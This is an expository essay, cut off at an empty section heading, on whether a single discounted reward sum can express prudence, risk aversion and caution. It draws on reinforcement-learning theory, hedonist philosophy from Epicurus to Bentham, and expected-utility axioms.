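# Can a single reward number rank long-term plans that weigh risk against caution?

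## Rewards, policies and what it means to rank them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well over many steps, when each action affects what it can do later. Researchers describe the agent's aim with a scalar reward, a single number that measures how good each step was. To compare two long-term plans, they add up the rewards from each plan, average the totals over the possible outcomes, and prefer the plan with the higher average. Economists compare streams of income or consumption in much the same way, and some philosophers treat the well-being in a life as the sum of how well its moments go.

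The method can rank any two plans, but a prudent person may not agree with the ranking. Some plans earn high rewards with a small ongoing risk of losing everything, while others earn less and continue indefinitely. A single total combines the size of the gains with their timing, uncertainty and permanence, which a person who cares about the future may want to weigh separately.

### The model and its terms

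The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, write it as a list of six items:

M = (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ)

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function τ gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and action, and μ₀ gives the chance of each starting state. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward also depends only on the current state and action.

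A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form it takes account only of the present state:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Broader definitions of a policy also let the choice depend on the past. For example, a person might spend freely only after a good year.

One course of events, from the first state and action onwards, is a trajectory or history. Its return is the discounted total of the rewards along it, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on:

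G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, points out that a γ below 1 keeps this total finite even if the run never ends, provided the rewards themselves stay within bounds. Chance usually has a hand in which trajectory comes about, so one policy has many possible returns. The value of the policy is their expectation, the mean weighted by probability:

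J(π) = E[G | π]

These values produce a policy ordering, in which π₁ ranks below π₂ exactly when J(π₁) < J(π₂). The ordering covers every policy, including mediocre and bad ones.

### A careful policy and a bold one

An example world has two states, working and ruined. In the working state, the agent can act carefully, for a reward of 1 and no risk of ruin, or boldly, for a reward of 2 and a 5% chance of ruin immediately afterwards. Ruin is what Murphy calls an absorbing state, one that leads only back to itself, with reward 0.

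An agent that is always careful receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that is always bold receives 2 now and has a 0.95 probability of being back in the same state one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 2 + 0.95γV, which gives V = 2/(1 − 0.95γ). The table adds two policies between these extremes.

| Policy | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
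|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 100 |
| Bold for one step, then careful | 10.6 | 96.1 |
| A fair coin at each step decides | 12.2 | 43.2 |
| Always bold | 13.8 | 33.6 |

The rewards and dangers are the same in both columns, but changing γ completely reverses the order. The switch occurs at a γ of about 0.952, a special case of the threshold derived in "Ruin, irreversible choices and compound growth".

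Murphy also gives a second reading of the discount factor, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the run will end at the next step whatever the agent does. This makes the reversal easier to understand. At γ = 0.9, a careful agent can expect ten steps and a bold one about seven, but the bold agent collects more in total because its reward per step is double. At γ = 0.99, the careful agent can expect a hundred steps and the bold one fewer than seventeen, so the doubled reward falls far short of making up for the lost steps.

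Expected values also don't show how much returns vary between runs. At γ = 0.9 the bold policy has the higher mean, but in about 26% of runs the agent is ruined within the first six steps and ends with a return below the careful agent's 10. At γ = 0.99 a bold agent needs 69 rewarded steps to beat the careful agent's 100, and only about 3 runs in 100 last that long.

Without discounting, the careful policy's expected total grows without limit, so J has no finite value to compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compares policies on endless runs by their running totals. Under its rule, one policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, the first policy's expected running total is never lower than the second's. The bold policy's expected total after n steps is 40(1 − 0.95ⁿ), which never reaches 40. The careful policy trails for 32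 steps, goes ahead at the 33rd and stays ahead, so it ranks higher.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that this kind of sum is enough for any goal. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field, and recommends dropping the other two and treating this one with nuance. Bowling and colleagues set out to find what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to affirm or refute it. Their analysis makes it possible to separate three claims that people often confuse.

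The weakest claim is that some number ranks the policies. Even this excludes some choosers. A person whose preferences run in a circle has no such number, and neither does a person who has no view at all on how two options compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. (The full conditions are the subject of "When preferences over futures can be written as a reward".)

A further claim is that the number is an expectation, meaning that each history has its own value and the policy's score is the average of those values. Ranking policies by mean return minus a penalty for variance also gives each policy a single number, but variance is a property of the whole distribution of histories, so no single history has one. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which such a penalty changes what the agent should do. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses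 a second reward of 0 or 1. If the two random rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This second policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds 2 points per unit of variance, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward.

The most demanding claim is that the expectation is of a sum of Markov rewards. The restriction comes from requiring the rewards to be Markov, because the worth of any history can be written as a sum of rewards. If u(h) is the worth of a history h, let the reward for each new step be the amount by which that step raises u. As Bowling and colleagues observe, these rewards always add up to the worth of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete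 memory of the past.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the task "always go in the same direction". An agent on a circular track can step left or right from any point. A history is worth 1 if the agent never turns round and 0 if it does, so a policy's score is the probability of never turning round, which is an expectation. If a Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then both steps are optimal at every point. A policy that zigzags is therefore optimal too, even though the task forbids zigzagging.

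The standard repair is to enlarge the state until it contains whatever part of the past matters. Because this is possible, Murphy remarks, the Markov assumption loses no generality. On the track, the state only needs to record the direction of the first step. In larger problems the record can be long or hard to define. Murphy gives the practical example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose goal is to shear a sheep for wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done it, so the designers of one system trained a reward model that takes the last several frames as input.

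Anyone who thinks reward cannot capture prudence therefore needs to say which of these claims is false. Claiming that no number can rank plans is a much stronger position than claiming that no memoryless reward can, and a better description of the state may be enough to resolve the second objection.

### Finding the best policy and ranking all of them

One standard for judging a reward requires only that the right policy rank first. This is trivial to meet for deterministic policies that depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate use a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 whenever it takes any other. The prescribed policy then has a value of 0, and any departure from it lowers the value.

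The recipe puts the intended policy first but doesn't control the order of the others. Add to the earlier example a reckless action, which gives a reward of 2 and brings ruin half the time, and suppose a designer wants the agent to be careful at γ = 0.99. Under the original rewards, the careful policy is worth 100, the bold one 33.6 and the reckless one about 4. Under the recipe, the careful policy scores 0, as intended. The bold policy scores about −16.8 because the agent receives a penalty at every step until ruin. The reckless policy reaches ruin much sooner, so it collects fewer penalties and scores about −2. The recipe therefore ranks the reckless policy second, although it is the worst of the three under the original rewards.

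This would not matter if the learner always found the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate argue that this is often impossible in complex environments, and they mention robotics, where a globally optimal policy is typically out of reach. The learner instead produces a suboptimal policy, so the reward has to rank the better suboptimal policies above the worse ones. For this reason, they count a task as expressed only if the reward reproduces the whole policy ordering. The same applies to people, who mostly choose among flawed plans because the best conceivable one is seldom available.

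Even the easier standard can't always be met. If two actions are both optimal in a state, any random mixture of them is also optimal, and no Markov reward can make a mixture the only optimum. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined requirements that fall between these standards or beside them: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours and a partial ordering of trajectories. They found that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but not all. In one type of counterexample, two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that the agent never reaches. The task accepts one policy and rejects the other, but every reward gives them the same value. Bowling and colleagues do not accept this as a failure of reward,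 since on their account goals concern histories and these policies produce identical ones. That seems right for a person comparing lives, because a choice one never faces makes no difference to the life. It is less convincing for someone who intends to move the policy to a new environment, where the agent may reach that state.

Demanding the complete ordering may still be too strict, since a reward that misplaces a few policies of nearly equal merit would do little harm in practice. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss can be when a designer approximates an inexpressible task with an ordinary reward. Without a bound on that loss, it is hard to say how much it matters that a reward cannot express a given task.

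### Prudence, risk aversion and caution

People use "careful" to describe at least three attitudes. Prudence is giving one's own future its due weight. Risk aversion is disliking spread in the possible results. Caution is avoiding irreversible harm. Any of the three can lead someone to prefer the careful policy in the example, so they are easy to confuse.

At γ = 0.99, prudence alone is enough to favour careful behaviour. The agent compares expected returns, with no added penalty for spread or ruin, and careful behaviour ranks higher because future rewards carry a lot of weight. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the reward from the present step. Bold behaviour gives that agent a reward of exactly 2 with certainty, so even extreme risk aversion gives it no reason to be careful.

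A risk-averse agent may refuse a gamble even when it has the higher mean. Skalse and Abate's illustration offers a reliable 5 or an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has a mean of 5.5, but many people would still take the 5. Economists usually model this with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. With the square root as utility, the reliable 5 scores about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66. Risk aversion can apply even when nothing irreversible is at stake. If the bold action paid 3 or 0 with equal probability and never led to ruin, a risk-averse agent might still decline it, while an agent that was only cautious would have no objection.

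Caution can also apply where there is no risk. Suppose the agent can sell out, taking 50 immediately and then entering ruin with certainty. The careful policy's return is also certain, so risk aversion doesn't affect the choice between them. An agent that maximises expected return sells out at γ = 0.9, where the careful policy is worth 10, but refuses at γ = 0.99, where it is worth 100. A cautious agent hesitates in both cases because ruin is permanent.

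Skalse and Abate study a requirement close to caution in this sense: the agent should always be able to return to the start state. An agent can obey it without ever going back, because it only requires that returning stay possible. They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as a requirement of this kind. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the requirement never really depended on the environment. The two-state example is an easy case, because there is only one state to avoid and the designer knows which it is. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of more than 11 for entering ruin puts the careful policy ahead of the bold one. But a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty. If the penalty is 12 and the reward for boldness rises from 2 to 3, the bold policy is worth about 16.6 and the careful policy 10, so the agent takes the risk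 again.

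## Pleasure as the single measure of a prudent life

A return is a total of rewards, but the formula doesn't specify what the rewards measure. Hedonists think they should measure pleasure, with pain counted as negative. *Hedonism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines "prudential hedonism" as the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go better in itself and only pain makes it go worse. On this view, money and everything else matter through the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. "Pleasure" is meant broadly and includes a fond memory as well as a massage.

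An argument leads from this view to a rule for planning:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. The pleasure or pain of every moment has a place on one numerical scale.
3. The value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments.
4. A prudent person makes life go as well as possible, and therefore maximises the sum.

This ranks lives whose course is known, but plans have uncertain results. Averaging the sums and averaging their square roots give the same ranking of known lives but can give different rankings of gambles, as in the earlier choice between a reliable 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. A hedonist who wants to maximise the expected sum therefore needs a further premise about risk (see "Risk aversion about the total").

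Many critics reject the claim that pleasure is the only good. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates describes a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster, and the thought of it leads his companion Protarchus to abandon hedonism. A modern hedonist can reply that pleasure is a conscious experience, so a creature unaware of its sensations has none. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, asked whether a satisfied fool leads a better life than a dissatisfied Socrates. He answered by dividing pleasures into higher ones, of the mind, and lower ones, of the body. This division preserves the claim that pleasure is the only good but makes pleasure harder to measure. If no amount of a lower pleasure could make up for losing a higher one, the two could not share an additive scale, because on such a scale enough hours of even the faintest pleasure would outweigh any higher one.

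### From the present moment to the whole life

The Cyrenaics, a school founded by Aristippus in the fourth century BCE, also considered pleasure the ultimate good, but they recommended immediate pleasures with little or no regard for the consequences. Few of their texts survive, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links this advice to their scepticism, since present bodily pleasure may be what a person can be most certain of.

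Doubt about the future justifies giving it less weight, but only in proportion to the doubt. In the two-state example, a Cyrenaic would act boldly, like the agent with γ = 0, but someone likely to survive many more steps does better by being careful.

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus (c. 341–271 BCE) gives a hedonist's case for looking ahead. He argues that because pleasure is our natural good, we should pass over pleasures that bring greater difficulties later, such as continual drinking and partying, and accept pains that lead to a greater and longer-lasting pleasure.

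Plato had already presented a similar idea in the *Protagoras*, where Socrates says that people call an enjoyment bad only when it deprives them of a greater pleasure or brings pains that outweigh it. Choosing well therefore requires an art of measurement. Plato compares the problem with eyesight, where nearby things look larger than distant things of the same size, but someone who can measure them isn't misled.

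Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, listed what such a measurement should include. The last column of this table shows where each item would go in a sum of rewards.

| Bentham's dimension | Meaning | Place in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | Size of the reward at a moment |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Number of moments with that reward |
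| Certainty | How likely it is | Probability used to weight the reward |
| Propinquity | How near in time it is | Discount factor, if nearness counts |
| Fecundity | Chance of more of the same feeling | Later rewards of the same sign |
| Purity | Whether the opposite feeling is likely to follow | Later rewards of the opposite sign |
| Extent | How many people feel it | Outside one person's sum |

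Bentham's list includes certainty and nearness, so his method anticipates expected value and discounting. But only intensity and duration have intrinsic value for an individual, and treating every item on the list as a separate merit would count some things twice. Fecundity and purity add nothing once the sum includes every later pleasure and pain. Nearness also adds nothing if it matters only because distant pleasures are less likely to arrive. A pleasure with an 80% chance of arriving already counts for 80% of its size, so deducting more for distance would count the same uncertainty twice. A hedonist who gives nearness any weight of its own has to reject Henry Sidgwick's principle that a smaller present good is not preferable to a greater future one. "Discounting the future" covers that dispute.

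### Epicurus as a maximiser of undiscounted reward

The resemblance between Epicurus's advice and reinforcement learning is the subject of an essay by the computer scientist Eleni Vasilaki. Vasilaki (2017), in *Is Epicurus the father of Reinforcement Learning?*, separates two meanings of "pleasure" in the *Letter*. One is the feeling of the moment, which corresponds to a reward r. The other is the overall aim, which corresponds to the total of all future rewards up to some final time T:

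R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Drinking, for instance, brings a positive reward at once and a negative one the next morning. Vasilaki found no discounting in Epicurus, and therefore left out the discount factor and used a finite series to keep the total finite. On this reading, Epicurus's practical advice resembles a table of action values, which are the total rewards expected from each action. For example, he values friendship highly and warns against pursuing romantic love too much, because it often brings jealousy and pain. His philosophy contains no procedure for learning these values step by step, but followers can use his advice without repeating his mistakes.

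The *Letter* clearly supports counting later pleasures and pains. It gives less support to adding them up, since its case against continual drinking would follow from any rule under which later pain makes a life worse. A more specific difficulty for Vasilaki's sum is that each term has a ceiling, because Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit in the complete absence of bodily and mental pain, which he identified with happiness.

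A life's total depends on the number given to a painless moment. If it scores 0 and painful moments score less, no life can total more than 0, and a painless death today ties with the best possible future. If it scores 1, a person already free of pain can raise the total only by living longer. Forty more painless years are then worth twice as much as twenty, and an early death is a large loss. Yet Epicurus taught that death is nothing to fear, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. The sum therefore fits his advice about drinking much better than it fits this teaching.

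The ceiling explains why an Epicurean would be careful. Without it, an undiscounted sum favours the bold action in the two-state example whenever 32 or fewer steps remain. With a ceiling of 1, the bold action gives no more reward than the careful one and still carries a 5% risk of ruin, so caution requires no dislike of risk. At γ = 0.9, the bold action is worth about 6.9 and the careful one 10, and the careful action is better at every discount factor above 0.

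### Measuring pleasure moment by moment

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the level of a person's pleasure. The person's happiness between two dates would be the area between the resulting curve and the zero line. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin turned this idea into a formal theory. Their basic quantity is instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a moment as the person reports it or an instrument records it. The theory applies where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are relevant to evaluating an outcome, and they don't claim that pleasure is the only good.

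Researchers have obtained such records in a few settings. Film viewers have moved a sliding knob to show how they felt, and colonoscopy patients have rated their discomfort every 60 seconds. Physicians' overall ratings of the patients' discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with the patients' own. This suggests that people use the scale in broadly similar ways, although a correlation can't show that one person's 6 is as painful as another's.

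Adding up pleasure over a lifetime also requires a true zero. A life of 60 years at a pleasure level of 5 totals 300, and a life of 80 years at a level of 4 totals 320, so the longer life is better. If the neutral point is actually 3 units higher, the levels become 2 and 1, the totals become 120 and 80, and the shorter life is better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that people can recognise a neutral state, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", much as they can recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold.

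Their main theorem rests on three axioms:

- Adding a neutral period does not change the total.
- Raising the pleasure of a moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These conditions hold exactly when the total orders experiences by the following integral, where u(t) is the rating at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 at the neutral point:

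U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

The function v is necessary because ratings may show only which of two moments is worse. If a person judges one minute of pain rated 8 to be as bad as four minutes rated 4, v must make each minute of the stronger pain four times as bad as a minute of the weaker one. The scale therefore depends partly on judgements about whole episodes, and those judgements yield a consistent v only if the values of moments add up. So the premise that moments have numerical values partly depends on the premise that those values can be added.

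### Whether the order of a life matters

The integral depends only on how long a person spends at each level of pleasure, so the order of events makes no difference. The philosopher J. David Velleman rejects this consequence in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to success and a peaceful retirement with one that falls from a blissful childhood to misery in old age. Even if both lives have the same total momentary well-being, he expects most people to think the improving life is better.

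He supports this by considering how people read biographies. If well-being were additive, a happy childhood would add a fixed amount to a life's total and permanently raise the lowest total that the life could reach. Readers of a biography's opening chapters don't usually think they have learned such a minimum. This is suggestive, but a hedonist could accept the minimum and answer that readers care about other things, such as what the person achieves.

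A hedonist may also suspect that people who prefer the improving life are imagining stronger pleasures and pains in adulthood. Velleman doubts this, since people would more naturally explain the preference by saying that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend additivity differently. They accept that a morning of tennis changes how enjoyable an afternoon walk is, but hold that the afternoon's instant utility already reflects the change. This accounts for the effects of order on experience, but it doesn't answer Velleman, who stipulates that the experiences are equally good and asks whether their arrangement still matters.

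A simple rule can express a preference for lives that improve. Suppose one life has pleasure levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four periods, and another has 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both total 20, but adding half the change from the first level to the last gives scores of 23 and 17. Each score is still a single number, and it can be a sum of step-by-step rewards if each reward includes half the change since the previous period. The state then has to record the previous level.

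Velleman's example of two marriages is harder to handle. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage lead to happiness as the relationship matures. In the other, they end in divorce, and an equally happy second marriage follows. Well-being is the same in both lives at every stage, so a bonus for improvement gives them the same score. Velleman still thinks the first life may be better, because its early troubles become the foundation of later happiness instead of being wasted. On his account, later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and so change what they contribute to the value of the life.

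Bowling and colleagues showed that rewards that depend on the whole past can reproduce any assignment of values to histories, including this one. The examples are therefore evidence against adding up the pleasure of separate moments, but not against giving each life a number. For that number to reflect these values, the record of a life must include why things happened as well as how they felt. Mitrouchev, in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, likewise finds philosophical problems with the axioms of separability and time neutrality, and suggests that theorists may need to reconsider them.

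### The cold-water experiment

If people prefer improving sequences only because of how they remember them, their preference is weak evidence about which life is better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how memory affects such choices. Thirty-two male students each had two painful trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed it to about 15 °C. Most of them still found the extra period unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand went first.

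The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so nobody who was minimising pain would choose it, but 22 of the 32 students did. Of the 21 students whose reported discomfort had fallen by at least two points during the extra period, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without continuous ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

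The researchers explain the choices by a "peak-and-end" pattern, in which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and final moments. On a scale from 0 to 14, the 21 students rated their discomfort at an average of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one about 6.5, so the long trial seems milder. Adding up the pain second by second would instead make the long trial worse by about 194 points, if the discomfort fell steadily over the extra 30 seconds (an average of 6.45 per second).

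Several findings suggest that memory misled the students. Most of those who chose the long trial remembered it as less uncomfortable overall, although it included everything in the short one. In later work, people who compared hypothetical records of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. The students also felt more relief after the short trial, so the long one did not leave them feeling better. Fifteen of the 32 did not report that the long trial had lasted longer, but the students' judgements of duration had little connection with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that most people had not used what they knew about the trials' length.

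Memory can mislead people here even if the sum is not the right measure. Calling the choice of the long trial a mistake requires only the principle that adding pain makes an episode worse, and many rules besides the sum satisfy it. One example is the rule from the four-period lives, which adds a bonus for improvement. With pain counted as negative, that rule would rank the long trial higher only if each point of improvement offset about 47 points of accumulated pain. With the weight of one half used above, it ranks the short trial higher. A person can therefore prefer an improving life without also preferring extra pain.

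The experiment also does not apply to cases like the two marriages. It concerned brief episodes in which people were passive and the events had no larger meaning. Velleman's readers compare complete descriptions instead of relying on memories, and people almost never make the cold-water mistake when they do that.

Memories still matter to a hedonist because they affect later choices. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, researchers left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of the cases, which many patients found less uncomfortable than what had come before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the procedure more favourably. The researchers wanted to know whether better memories could make people more willing to return for an examination they needed. If so, the extra minute could improve the lifetime sum of pleasure and pain, since its small discomfort might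 prevent much greater suffering later.

### Why reward need not be pleasure

In reinforcement learning, reward determines how policies rank, whether or not it is pleasant. Even its zero point can be arbitrary. If an agent's run never ends, adding 3 to every reward, including the reward in ruin, raises every policy's discounted total by 3/(1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. But human lives differ in length, so adding 3 units of pleasure to every moment of each life can change which life is best, as the comparison of 60 and 80 years showed.

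Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identify reward with pleasure but distinguish both from happiness. They set aside whether an agent consciously feels anything. Their definition compares what the agent gets with what it expected, where V̂ is its own estimate of future reward:

happiness = r + γV̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning algorithms use it to correct the estimate. It combines how much better or worse a reward is than expected with any change in expected future rewards. In one illustration, an airline passenger receives a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small gain, but the news lowers her expectations for the future so much that she is unhappy overall.

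An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the careful agent correctly expects a total reward of 10, and its happiness at every step is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The bold agent expects about 13.8. Its happiness is about 0.62 at each step it survives and −11.8 at the step that ruins it, and the probability-weighted average is zero. Expected happiness is therefore the same for both policies when each agent's expectations are accurate, even though the policies' expected rewards differ.

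Expectations also explain how happiness and reward can move in opposite directions. If the agent's way of estimating future reward stays fixed, its later estimates cancel in the discounted sum of its happiness, and the total equals the return minus what it expected at the start. A careful agent that expects 5 and receives 10 has a total happiness of 5. A bold agent that expects and receives 13.8 gets more reward, but its total happiness is zero.

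As long as the estimate stays fixed, maximising happiness and maximising reward rank policies in the same order. The rankings differ when an agent can choose its own expectations, because it could make itself happy at every step by keeping its estimate below the worst possible total. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not act sensibly, and that an agent that explicitly maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

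It is unclear whether the definition matches human happiness. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 participants chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated how happy they were. Predictions from a model based on the definition had a mean correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because expected rewards in the experiment were close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

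## When preferences over futures can be written as a reward

The agents in Daswani and Leike's theory already have rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask where such numbers get their meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and matters only because it combines with other rewards to rank ways of behaving. On this view, someone first ranks possible futures by preference, and a reward function is right if it reproduces that ranking.

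Some preferences over futures cannot be written as a reward. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which we can assign a number to each outcome so that ranking gambles by their expected number matches a person's preferences. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, under which that number can be broken up into Markov rewards.

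### Four conditions on gambles

Consider a skipper who fishes for a living. Offshore she may have a rich season or lose her boat, while inshore she can count on a modest season. She ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories, and pL + (1 − p)M stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. The expected utility axioms apply to any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: she finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both. She can always compare a season offshore with one inshore, even if her answer is that they are equally good.
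- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. If she prefers a rich season to a modest one and a modest one to losing the boat, she prefers a rich season to losing the boat.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0. If she prefers cod to herring, she also prefers "cod if the coin lands heads, nothing if tails" to "herring if heads, nothing if tails".
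- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, some p makes pL + (1 − p)N exactly as good as M. Some chance of losing the boat makes the pursuit of a rich season exactly as good as a sure modest one.

The usual defence of transitivity is that someone whose preferences violate it can lose money and gain nothing. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, the person pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The person then has C again and is three pence poorer.

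Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) argue for the independence axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. The skipper's choice makes no difference if the coin shows tails, and she would rather have the cod if it shows heads, so she has no reason to choose the herring. Many people's attitudes to risk still conflict with this axiom, as "Tail risk and plans that are later abandoned" explains.

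Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expectation ranks every lottery as the person does. The proof also shows how to find u. Let a rich season have utility 1 and losing the boat utility 0. If the skipper is indifferent between a sure modest season and a 90% chance of a rich season with a 10% chance of losing the boat, a modest season has utility 0.9. An offshore trip with a 60% chance of a rich season, a 35% chance of a modest one and a 5% chance of losing the boat then has expected utility 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.915, so she prefers the trip to a sure modest season.

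The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, since any other zero point and unit would give the same ranking. The ratios between differences also stay the same. On any scale that fits her preferences, the drop from a modest season to losing the boat is nine times as large as the rise from a modest season to a rich one.

### A reward that remembers everything

The theorem treats each outcome as a single item, and that item can be a whole history. A skipper who satisfies the four axioms therefore has a utility for every possible career. That is enough to give her the history-dependent reward described earlier, which credits each step with the change it makes in u. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history with step t added at the end, this reward is

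r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the skipper wants exactly one offshore season in the next two, because one would pay her debts and a second would be a needless risk. A two-season history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one offshore season and 0 otherwise, and every shorter history has utility 0. A second season inshore then earns a reward of 1 if the first was offshore and 0 if the first was inshore. Her action and its immediate results are the same in both cases, so the reward has to depend on the first season as well.

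With two seasons this is easy to record. But if an agent sees one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each step, the number of possible histories quadruples with each step and passes a trillion at the twentieth. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can reasonably learn from one. A designer also learns little from such a reward, since it is just the utility of the whole history divided among the steps.

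### A fifth condition for rewards without memory

To find out when a Markov reward is enough, Bowling and colleagues look at how an extra step changes the strength of a preference. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A be the future that begins with step t and continues with A. The preference for A over B, when both follow t, is γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

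Moving the negative terms across gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, and the equation holds exactly when the person is indifferent between the two:

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

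The sign ∼ means "is exactly as good as". This condition is the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, and it must hold for every step t and every pair of futures, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. It no longer involves utility, so one can test it by offering people gambles. For example, if γ(t) is 0.9, the probabilities are about 53% and 47%.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r(t) and discount γ(t) give

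u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history, in which nothing happens. The main step of the proof is short. Let B in the axiom be the empty history, so that u(B) = 0 and u(t·B) is the utility of t alone. Calling that utility r(t) turns the axiom into the formula. In the other direction, any preferences that follow the formula also satisfy the axiom, because r(t) cancels when one compares t·A with t·B.

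Applying the formula again and again gives a discounted sum:

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This has the same form as the return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 0 means nothing after that step counts, as at the end of a game, and a discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a single fixed discount, but an example by the computer scientist Silviu Pitis, discussed in "Discounting the future", gives a reason to let the discount vary.

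The reward r and the discount γ both come from the person's preferences. If a quiet year at home has utility 1 and two such years have utility 1.9, then r is 1 and γ is 0.9, because 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that sorts single and repeated steps from worst to best and finds the break-even odds between them.

The theorem also fixes the zero point of reward. A step has a reward above 0 exactly when having that step alone is better than having nothing. Adding 3 to every reward can change the ranking here, because the person also compares histories of different lengths. When all runs are endless, it changes no ranking, as the earlier section on pleasure showed.

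### Delay and independence from the past

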